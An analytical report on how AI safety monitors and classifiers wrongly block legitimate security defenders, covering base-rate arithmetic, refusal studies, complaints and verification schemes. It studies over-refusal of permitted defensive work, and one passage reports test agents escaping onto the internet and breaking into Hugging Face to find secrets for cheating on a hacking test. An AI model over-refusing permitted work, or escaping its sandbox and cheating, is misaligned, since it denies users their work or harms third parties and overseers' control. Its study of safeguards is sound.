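The testing firm knows the scope, so it can make this comparison more easily than the developer can. OpenAI tells customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed action against the approved scope before the agent carries it out. This should catch honest mistakes, but it won't stop a criminal, who controls his own agent and has no approved scope.

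Reading the model's reasoning would not settle the question either, because the model has no information about whether the hospital agreed. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### From a flag to a suspension

Under its API rules, OpenAI can withdraw a model from an account when the account's suspicious cyber traffic passes a threshold. The restriction seems to normally last a week, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back before "the 7-day period" ends.

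Who loses access depends on an optional field called `safety_identifier`. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can use it to attach a stable code to each request, showing which of its users sent it. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, recommends making the code by scrambling the user's email address or internal ID, so that OpenAI receives no personal information. If the code is missing, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation because of one user, whereas with the code it may suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. OpenAI doesn't mention review or warnings before it suspends a whole organisation.

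Suppose the testing firm has twenty testers who all reach the model through one internal tool. If the tool doesn't send identifiers, their traffic looks like one very active attacker. A week of exploitation work by one tester could cut off the other nineteen, including a colleague who is helping another client remove a real intruder. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers partly to prevent such disruption.

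The seven days mean something different in OpenAI's general procedure for GPT-5. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it stops the organisation's access. When it is highly confident of a violation, OpenAI can also block an identifier completely, and it says it currently cannot unblock one. It says it may restrict identifiers over suspicious work in biology or chemistry, but in its cyber rules it describes the loss of access as temporary.

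Customers with zero data retention face these account-level restrictions too. Testing firms have good reason to want zero retention, because their prompts may describe vulnerabilities in a client's network. However, a reviewer presumably has less evidence to consider when OpenAI has not stored the conversation. These customers may also learn less about what went wrong, because OpenAI leaves the standard description blank when it sends alerts about zero-retention requests to their software. Some alerts temporarily include a generated explanation.

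People who use Codex or ChatGPT directly can face a milder restriction. If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on everything that account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security. The checks can carry over from one product to the other, and new activity that looks risky extends them. A penetration tester who continues her normal work may therefore remain under them for the length of a project.

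In February 2026, OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. The rules for GPT-5.6 and Astra show that account-level checks remain important, which is consistent with OpenAI's concern about operations whose individual steps are permissible.

### What a flag changes for Astra users

A flag can change how Astra itself behaves. OpenAI trained the model with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use scenarios that the standard policy allows. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for these users.

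A wrongly flagged penetration tester might not lose much, because Astra's standard safeguards already block most of her work. In OpenAI's tests with those safeguards on, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit and 7.4% of red-team tasks. The stricter boundary matters more to researchers whose dual-use work the standard policy still permits. Astra would refuse more of the work it had helped them with the week before, and unless OpenAI told them about the flag, they could easily blame the wording of their requests. If they then reworded and resent a request several times, that may look like an attempt to get around a safeguard.

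OpenAI may act against dual-use activity when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern escalating towards harm. Its examples for cybersecurity are repeated attempts to chain exploits and to do vulnerability research at scale. A legitimate vulnerability researcher could do both as part of their normal work. Depending on the case, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field and may flag valuable defensive work.

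### Appeals

Users can appeal a warning, suspension or closure through a link in the email that announces it. OpenAI asks people appealing a warning or closure to explain their activity and why they think the decision was wrong, and it doesn't guarantee that a review will restore a closed account. Users can report problems with the extra checks in Codex and ChatGPT by giving a response a thumbs-down, but this doesn't lift the checks immediately. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks clearly benign or authorised work, users can write to support with the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

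An appeal lets the tester explain her contract to a person, who could in principle contact the hospital. But a penetration test often lasts only a week or two, so a correct decision that takes several days may come too late to be useful.

An appeal can fail to settle whether a ban was a mistake, as in one user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. The writer, who claims to recruit for offensive-security jobs, had pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them. OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with what the writer took to be a form reply, sent without human review. Nobody has confirmed the writer's story, and the writer can only guess at what triggered the ban. The résumés are a plausible cause, because a list of a red teamer's skills contains much of the vocabulary of an attack.

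According to Anthropic's published totals, it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals therefore succeeded, and fewer than 0.4% of bans were reversed. The true share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4%, because most banned users never appealed. The totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many successful appeals came from security researchers.

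## Why a monitor with few errors still flags many defenders

Because attackers are rare, most of the accounts a monitor flags can belong to honest users even if it classifies almost every account correctly. If a monitor checks a million honest users and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it flags a thousand honest people, which may be far more than the number of attackers there are to find.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

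Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are really malicious, depends on how many attackers there are to begin with (the base rate), how many of them the monitor catches, and how many honest users it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule combines the three. In words, precision is the number of attackers flagged divided by the number of all accounts flagged. In symbols:

P(A | F) = P(A) × P(F | A) ÷ [P(A) × P(F | A) + P(not A) × P(F | not A)]

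Here A means that the account belongs to an attacker, F means that the monitor flags it, and P(F | A) is the probability that the monitor flags an attacker's account.

People who judge an alarm by intuition tend to ignore P(A), a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this idea to computer security. It starts with the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

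Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. If a detector catches both and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. Missing some intrusions lowers that share much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real when the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

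More than twenty years later, Robert Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field had largely forgotten the lesson. He considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets, close to the best result he found in the literature. The detector would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about 12 an hour, so the network would need roughly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

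An AI developer can avoid hiring the analysts by letting software block the request or restrict the account, but the user then has to deal with any false alarm.

### An invented population

The numbers below are invented because no developer has published real ones. They describe a service with a million accounts and a monitor accurate enough to satisfy most engineers.

| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
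|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| People doing legitimate security work | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 979,900 | 0.05% | 490 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.26% | 2,585 |

Only 95 of the 2,585 flagged accounts belong to attackers, so precision is 3.7%. The monitor wrongly flags 2,490 of the 999,900 honest users, an overall false-positive rate of 0.25%. Security workers make up 2% of the accounts but about 80% of the false alarms.

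Catching all 100 attackers would raise precision only to 3.9%, and halving the error rate among security workers would raise it to 6%. The result also depends on the base rate, which is a guess. With 1,000 attackers instead of 100, precision would be about 28%, but most flags would still be wrong.

The same monitor can look good or bad depending on the measure. Erbacher found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. One is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, which is 0.25% for the invented monitor. Another is the share of flags that are wrong, which is 96% for the same monitor. He also rejects accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, because the huge number of harmless cases dominates it. The invented monitor is 99.75% accurate, but a monitor that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate.

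### How errors build up in long sessions

An error rate also depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson treated ten log entries as one event and acknowledged that a more detailed study would need different units for different detectors and attacks. The choice matters a lot for AI agents because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A monitor that checked each tool call would have many more chances to make a mistake than one that checked each request.

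Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls, and a mistake on one call doesn't change the chance of a mistake on any other. The chance that a session of 500 harmless calls passes without a flag is then 0.999^500, or about 61%. The developer could truthfully report an error rate of one in a thousand even though about 39% of these sessions would be wrongly flagged at least once.

If one flag were enough to restrict an account, the monitor would soon restrict many honest users. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that owners of ordinary computer systems face the same dilemma: acting on every signal is costly because so few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies", which let the owner wait before acting on a signal. Similarly, OpenAI restricts accounts only after suspicious traffic passes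 a threshold, which it doesn't publish.

A threshold of three flags per session works well for ordinary users. If the monitor flags 0.1% of their calls, only about 1.4% of 500-call sessions reach the threshold. But a red teamer's work looks hostile much more often. Even if the monitor passes 98% of her calls, she can expect ten flags in a 500-call session and has a 99.7% chance of reaching three.

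Raising the threshold would help her, but it would help a criminal just as much if his agent ran the same commands.

The period over which the developer counts flags also matters. If the developer counts over twenty such sessions, an ordinary user can also expect ten flags, and her chance of reaching three is again 99.7%. A threshold that doesn't account for how much someone uses the service will eventually restrict its heaviest users, whatever they do.

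### When errors come in clusters

Real errors cluster, though treating them as independent simplifies the arithmetic. A suspicious file stays in the conversation, so the monitor may flag it again on the next call. Classifiers also misjudge particular kinds of work, so a programmer whose job consists of requests inside Anthropic's safety margin will run into the same block repeatedly.

The next table keeps the average error rates the same but changes how the flags are grouped. In the second row, they come in bursts of five, as might happen if a file kept triggering the monitor until the agent moved on. In the third row, the monitor flags either every call in a session or none.

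| How false flags arrive | Ordinary user: any flag | Ordinary user: three or more | Red teamer: any flag | Red teamer: three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39% | 1.4% | Almost 100% | 99.7% |
| In bursts of five | 10% | 10% | 87% | 87% |
| All or none in a session | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |

When flags come in bursts, an ordinary user is less likely to be flagged at all but about seven times more likely to reach the threshold of three. Waiting for a third flag protects people only if the second and third add new evidence. If the same file triggered all three, the developer has acted on one piece of evidence. It could instead count repeated flags on the same material as one.

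The last row is reassuring for the red teamer only if the 2% of sessions wrongly flagged are spread randomly across users. If the monitor flags work in her specialty, she and the few others who do that work will lose every session.

The average error rate can stay the same even if all the false flags fall on one small group. If everyone makes the same number of calls, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of the calls made by one user in fifty, and never flags anyone else, also has an average error rate of 0.1% per call. In a 500-call session, almost everyone in that group would reach three flags.

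### What a published average leaves out

OpenAI expects its checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic". If 1,000 of the million hypothetical accounts belonged to penetration testers, the checks could interrupt 900 of them and still affect 0.09% of all accounts.

Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper limit on total disruption but doesn't measure the false-positive rate. The figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as cybersecurity.

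Anthropic's figure is an average across all users, so it is a poor measure of how often the safeguards flag defenders. If security work made up 2% of sessions, every one of those sessions could trigger the safeguards, along with 3% of the rest, and the average would still be under 5%. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took the figure for a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and objected that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often in testing. That result is consistent with Anthropic's average because the tests covered security prompts rather than all use.

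This happened in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) states that the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Biologists could therefore hardly use the model for their work, even though the average was under 5%. The August update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

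Benchmarks show similar differences between kinds of work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% because of the safeguards. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it, for a combined score of 22.0%. If the combined score is a simple average over tasks, about 15% of them were diverted, three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions.

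Developers should therefore report error rates by type of user. A useful report would cover penetration testers, malware analysts, incident responders and ordinary programmers separately, giving the share of each group who were wrongly blocked at least once in a week and the share who lost access. Erbacher makes a related demand, that researchers study false positives as carefully as the attacks they detect, including what the errors have in common.

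Such a report would also have to state what counts as an error. Anthropic doesn't count blocking general users' penetration tests as an error, because it intends to block them. If 1,500 of the 2,000 flagged security workers in the invented population were doing penetration tests, a developer using the same rule could report 990 false positives instead of 2,490 without changing any decisions.

The main practical objection is that developers don't know what most users do for a living. A sample would be enough, though, and in June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of Fable 5's class, partly to help it find false positives. A developer could also check how often it had blocked verified users before it verified them. That would probably overstate the problem, since blocked users have more reason to apply for verification, but it would be far more informative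 than an average over all users.

### Why verifying defenders helps other users

Most of the false alarms come from one small group, so a developer can remove most of them by identifying that group's members. Suppose the developer verifies all 20,000 security workers and moves them to a separate check with looser rules, and none of the 100 attackers gets verified. The original monitor now flags 95 attackers and 490 other people, so its precision rises from 3.7% to 16.2% without any change to the software. A flag on an unverified account is now stronger evidence of an attacker, because the most common innocent explanation, that the user works in security, no longer applies.

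Ordinary users are still flagged at a rate of 0.05%, but they benefit if the developer uses the time it saves to examine each case properly. At the 12 cases an hour in Erbacher's example, which is surely too fast for judging a whole account, 2,585 flags take about 215 hours to review and 585 take about 49. With fewer flags, the developer could have a person look at every account before suspending it. It could also use the time saved to handle a stricter threshold that catches a few more attackers, which might leave ordinary users worse off.

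The looser check would still wrongly flag some verified users. If it flagged 1% of them, that would be 200 people instead of 2,000.

Verification is also unlikely to reach every security worker. If 4,000 of them remain unverified, the original monitor still wrongly flags 400 of those, and precision is 9.6%. Each unverified worker still has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, but a reviewer may now be less inclined to believe them, assuming that a real tester would have applied for verification.

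## What is known about how often defenders are blocked

No developer publishes the share of penetration testers or incident responders that its safeguards block. The best public evidence is a study of student defenders, which gives a refusal rate for models from 2024, and a series of complaints from professionals. The complaints are about models from 2026 and don't include a refusal rate.

### The student competition study

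*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers treated every request as legitimate because it came from an approved contest. Each conversation was a single request and answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

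Software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a set of phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm unable to". The category was meant to cover flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and vague answers that avoided usable detail.

| Requests | Counted as refusals |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
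| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With an attack word / without one | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation / without one | 21.8% / 11.6% |
| With an attack word and authorisation / with an attack word only | 50.0% / 28.7% |

The study's 12.2% already includes vague answers, but the blog post *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the figure as outright refusals and says that vague answers would push it higher.

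The attack words were eleven terms such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused requests containing one of them 2.72 times as often as other requests. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word and that they accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Nearly nine in ten refused requests contained none of the eleven words, so a model that ignored those words would still refuse most of the same requests.

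In the paper's follow-up analysis, Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. One that used a numerical representation of each request's meaning reached an AUC of 0.83. Another, given only whether the request contained attack words or a statement of authorisation, reached 0.57, little better than chance. This suggests the models were probably reacting to the subject of a request more than to particular words.

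### Stating permission made refusals more likely

Students who mentioned the competition, or said they were on the defending team, got more refusals than those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may be treated as confirmation that the request is sensitive, or that it may resemble the false claims of permission people use in jailbreaks.

A third possibility is that students explained themselves mainly when their requests sounded harmful. One student, who wanted to train a team, asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Training is a legitimate purpose, but the request would look suspicious with or without that explanation.

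To test the effect of the statements of authorisation, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove them from the requests and leave the technical content unchanged. The refusal rate for these requests fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, close to the 11.6% for requests that never mentioned authorisation. This is better evidence that the statements themselves increased refusals. However, the group probably contained only 100 to 150 requests, so the fall amounts to about ten fewer refusals. Models also vary in how they answer the same request, and the paper reports no control in which the original requests were run again.

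The 50% rate for requests with both an attack word and a statement of authorisation is even weaker evidence. It is the highest rate in the study, but judging by the other percentages, it is based on about ten requests.

Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverified claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5, which suggests that the effect of such claims varies by model. Campbell's post also reports that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, but not when attack words or claims of permission also appeared. The post gives no figures for this effect.

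### How reliable the figures are

Three of the researchers checked the software by labelling 200 answers themselves. The software counted 50% of the answers as refusals and the researchers counted 35%. Their labels matched the software's on 80% of the answers. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion is doubtful. If the software found 100 refusals, the researchers found 70 and the two disagreed on 40 answers, the software must have wrongly labelled 35 answers as refusals and missed 5 real ones. The paper calls the sample random, but the software labelled half of it as refusals, compared with 12.2% of the full set, so the sample probably included extra refusals by design. If it consisted of 100 answers the software labelled as refusals and 100 it did not, the same error rates in the full set would mean that about 100 of the 291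 labelled refusals were not refusals, and that the software missed about 100 others. The total would then be roughly right, although the second estimate rests on only five missed cases.

The software's mistakes probably distort the breakdown by task more than the total, because they are unlikely to be spread evenly across tasks. The phrases it counted as refusals included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which are common in good answers about malware. If a model correctly tells a student that a file is potentially malicious, the software counts that helpful answer as a refusal. Such phrases may also help explain why system hardening, which involves no attack, had the highest refusal rate.

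Even if the labels were perfect, the study's results might not apply to the professionals whom the 2026 safeguards affect. The students were defending, so their requests provide little evidence about penetration testing or exploit development. Only about 5% of the requests contained an attack word, and the share would probably be higher for a malware analyst. All three models date from 2024, and the study measured refusals in the models' answers, whereas a professional in 2026 also faces classifiers and account monitors. The rates could be higher or lower now.

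The study also doesn't show how the refusals affected the teams. Campbell and colleagues write that they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report what they found.

### Other tests of false refusals

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 had already introduced a false refusal rate for security prompts. FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark on national security and public safety, measures excessive refusals and successful jailbreaks. Neither used requests from defenders at work, so Campbell and colleagues consider their dataset the first of its kind from a real event.

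*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks measure how well agents complete offensive tasks but neglect the question of when agents should refuse. The paper proposes a way to decide this. Any test of false refusals needs such a method, because counting them requires first deciding which requests deserved an answer.

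### Complaints from exploit developers and offensive researchers

The evidence on 2026 models is mostly individual accounts. Forkast cites a February report by CSO Online that lockouts were becoming more common among authorised penetration testers and security researchers.

The complaints about Claude Code came in early April. PiunikaWeb reported that exploit developers, including Tim Becker, were suddenly getting errors on work the tool had accepted a few days before. Some had to restart their sessions. The problem also affected people who were not developing exploits. A user reported on GitHub that Claude Code's agents failed when they encountered security-related content in a project's code, and a developer known as Theo got an error when he asked the tool to analyse its own source code.

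Anthropic acknowledged on its help page that the new protections might flag legitimate work and offered a form for requesting an exemption. PiunikaWeb could not find out how long approval took.

Complaints in June about Fable 5's strict safeguards are harder to interpret because US export controls took the model offline within days of its launch. Experts in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* warned that this restriction could backfire on defenders, but a shutdown affects everyone, so their warning is not evidence about false positives.

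In July the complaints came from people whose job is to find and exploit flaws. Blasting News' *IA e cybersecurity* (2026), an Italian article, gives the views of several:

- Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense prefers open models that he can run locally to cloud models whose restrictions would compromise his research.
- An anonymous researcher finds the leading models almost unusable for offensive research without Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.
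- Chris Thompson, chief executive of RemoteThreat, says that the safeguards are inconsistent and can change from day to day.
- Giuseppe Cali has no trouble with them. He uses AI only for the first stage of reverse engineering and doesn't ask it to find bugs or write advanced exploits.

Cali's answer is useful because people who have had no trouble rarely appear in such articles. It is also consistent with Anthropic's policy of allowing reverse engineering of malware by default but blocking exploit development.

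In the same month, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) described researchers leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. The two articles may well draw on the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence of a trend.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of defenders being blocked comes from an incident response. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

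Hugging Face's security team then had to work out what the agents had done. According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first used leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which included large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

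News reports disagreed about which models had refused. Fortune (2026) wrote of one unnamed model from a leading US company, whereas CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported that leading US models had declined. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face later named Claude Opus and Fable in its timeline and complained that their safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. Both are Anthropic models, and Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so a single analysis could easily have reached both.

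According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already begun to reconstruct the attack with its own open-source models when OpenAI's staff made contact. This confirms that Hugging Face switched to those models, but not why.

Anthropic considers incident response and reverse engineering malware benign, so at least some of these blocks were probably errors by its own standards. Hugging Face's material was very hard for a classifier to judge because it contained the attackers' real commands and exploits. The intruders had also taken about 17,600 actions, far too many for the team to reconstruct by hand.

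In August Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published a much-discussed post on what it calls the "safety penalty", the time defenders lose when safeguards get in their way. Its example of a refused investigation is again Hugging Face, and it includes no test or refusal data from Talos, so it adds an argument but no second incident. An article about the post, *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026), names David Bianco as the post's author and repeats that the Claude models had refused a large part of the work.

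Talos also claims that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Some delay seems inevitable, but it may have been short. Hugging Face wrote that its AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

### An engineer repairing his own product

The most recent complaint, from November, comes from someone outside the security profession. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a project he was working on. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix. When he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped the work.

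He had run into the problem before. When somebody publishes code that exploits a flaw in software his service uses, he needs to know whether an attacker could adapt it to attack his systems. Claude passed such questions to an older model, which also resisted helping.

The engineer could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting, losing data-retention exemptions and providing an identity document with no assurance of approval. He instead used open-weight models on European servers, including GLM 5.3, to prove that the flaw was real, help fix it and check the repair.

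The engineer doesn't say exactly which step triggered the block. Anthropic lets everyone use its models to patch known flaws, so blocking the patch itself would look like a clear mistake. But if Claude was trying to prove the flaw with a working attack, as GLM later did in some form, it may have crossed into exploit development. The engineer would reasonably see proving the flaw and patching it as parts of one repair.

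### What the complaints can show

Everyone in the table below may have had a legitimate purpose, but Anthropic deliberately blocks some of this work, so it wouldn't count those blocks as errors.

| Work and month | Basis of the account | An error under Anthropic's 2026 rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit development, April | Users' posts | No, because Anthropic blocks it by default |
| Ordinary coding near security-related content, April | An issue on GitHub | Probably |
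| Offensive research, July | Second-hand article | Mostly no |
| Analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, July | The company's own disclosure | Probably, for at least part of the work |
| Repair of the engineer's own product, November | First-hand blog post | Yes for the fix, less clearly for a proof of the flaw |

A better classifier could correct the errors, but it would not help the exploit developers, because even a classifier that followed Anthropic's rules perfectly would block them. They need a different rule or verified access.

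The complaints show that errors occur, including in urgent work, but not how often. Suppose 20,000 security workers use a model. If its safeguards blocked 200 of them in a week, a few would probably write angry posts, and the same might happen if they blocked 10,000. The number of posts depends at least as much on who has a blog or a large following as on how many people were blocked. People who had no trouble would have little reason to post.

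Fortune, CNA, noze, Forkast, Antipov and Cisco Talos all discuss the refusals at Hugging Face, so a reader searching for cases of blocked defenders could mistake their coverage for six separate cases.

Most of the named complaints concern Anthropic. This may be because its safeguards are stricter than OpenAI's, because more security researchers use Claude Code, or because they complain when a favourite tool gets worse. The accounts are not enough to compare the companies.

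### Effects on defenders' work

The simplest effect of a block is repeated work. An exploit developer who restarts a session must explain the program and the failed attempts again. A user whose request goes to an older model may be refused again, as the engineer was.

Unpredictable refusals may harm defenders as much as strict rules do. A testing firm can plan around a rule that Claude never writes exploits more easily than around a tool that writes them one day and stops a few days later, as the April complaints describe. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, found similar inconsistency in Claude Mythos Preview. According to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*, the model refused a direct request for a demonstration attack on live infrastructure, but complied with the same request after an unrelated change to its environment.

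Refusals could also cause more trouble when an agent does the work. A person who sees a refusal can do the job by hand, but Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent might fail silently and report that it had secured a system when it had not. This worry is reasonable, but they tested single requests, not agents.

The most consequential reported effect is the move to open-weight models. Hugging Face saw an advantage in this because the attackers' data and the credentials in the logs stayed on its own systems. According to SC Media, the company now advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, partly to avoid what it calls "guardrail lockout".

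Talos acknowledges that this advice is easier to follow for Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models, than for most security teams. Other organisations may wait months for suitable processors and then need specialists to run them. Talos suggests cheaper arrangements, such as renting managed machines for a model of the organisation's choice, or keeping a smaller model in reserve for requests that the main one refuses. It also raises the possibility of an industry paying for a shared model, though all the members would need it at once if the whole sector were attacked.

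Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning with closed models. If they still lag on difficult security work, a defender who switches to one avoids occasional refusals but gets weaker help with all of that work.

Talos's most useful suggestion for measuring the problem is that organisations record how often their models refuse. A large security firm knows what its staff were working on and which clients had given permission, so it could tell which requests were legitimate far better than a model developer can. If several firms published these counts by type of work, they would provide the rates that individual complaints lack.

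*When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (October 2026), from CrowdStrike, another security company, describes how a safeguard's reaction can be a sign of a security problem that defenders can act on. If a model stops while reviewing an organisation's code, the part it was reading may deserve a closer look. This is only a hint, and it becomes less useful for locating flaws the more often the safeguard reacts to harmless code.

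### Starting strict and loosening later

Developers can reply that safeguards should be too strict at launch, because they can remove a block later but can't take back an exploit already given to a criminal. They also know least about a model's misuse at release, and ordinary traffic then shows them which blocks they can safely remove. Anthropic took this approach when it gave Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin. OpenAI did the same with Astra, warning that the model's safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately intended.

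Developers have some reason for caution. CNA notes that in recent breaches, attackers tricked models into treating the work as legitimate defense. A safeguard that allowed requests from everyone who appeared to be a defender would have helped these attackers.

Critics answer that strict safeguards mainly restrain people who obey them. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Becker argued in April that a sophisticated attacker would run a model privately, because sending an undisclosed flaw to Anthropic's public API would risk wasting it. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue called for all defenders everywhere to have more powerful models without restrictions.

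Becker is probably right about the most careful attackers. Talos reports that state-sponsored groups used commercial models until developers banned them, then moved to models they run themselves. But Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts shows that many less careful attackers also use commercial models. A block can still hinder them if the open alternative is worse or takes some skill to set up.

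The argument for starting strict also assumes that developers later loosen their safeguards. Anthropic's record in 2026 mostly supports this, since Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both interrupted defenders less than Fable 5 had. But Fable 5.1, the more capable of the two, was again the stricter. If each stronger model starts with strict safeguards, defenders who need the best model available will spend much of their time under them, even if developers reliably loosen them later.

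An overly strict classifier at launch can also do harm that loosening it later doesn't undo. A vulnerability researcher can perhaps wait two months for a better classifier, but an incident responder can't. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the intrusion, which may help in a future attack but was too late for the first analysis of this one.

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, wants developers to replace the single refusal layer that everyone faces with controlled access to particular capabilities. He told CNA that simply removing the safeguards would not solve the problem. Controlled access would help an incident responder only if the developer had approved her before the break-in.

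## How developers verify defenders, and who cannot qualify

When a defender applies for relaxed safeguards, a developer can check her legal identity, professional role, account security and authorisation for the work. Developers check some of these much more thoroughly than others.

### What each check proves

| Check | Typical evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | A passport and a live selfie, or a company's registration number | A real person or company is behind the account | Whether they do security work |
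| Professional role | A certificate, credit for a reported flaw or a redacted test report | The applicant has the skills or has done such work before | What they will do with the model |
| Account security | A hardware key or short-lived credentials | Whoever logs in holds the approved key | Who that is, and what they want |
| Authorisation | A promise that the system's owner approves each test | The organisation knows the rule and has accepted it | Whether the owner agreed to today's test |

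An identity document ties the account to a person the developer can ban and the police can look for. Anthropic asks individuals for the physical document, not a photocopy, and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks probably deter some criminals, but a dishonest applicant can pass them with a genuine passport.

Evidence of a professional role shows skill better than it shows honesty. To earn the OSCP, one of the certificates Anthropic accepts, candidates break into practice machines in a timed exam. A criminal could pass it too, and his skill would make him more dangerous. Credit for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, is somewhat better evidence of honesty, because it usually means the applicant reported a flaw instead of selling it. A redacted report suggests the firm has carried out a test,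 but if the redaction hides the client's name, a reviewer can't ask the client about it. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

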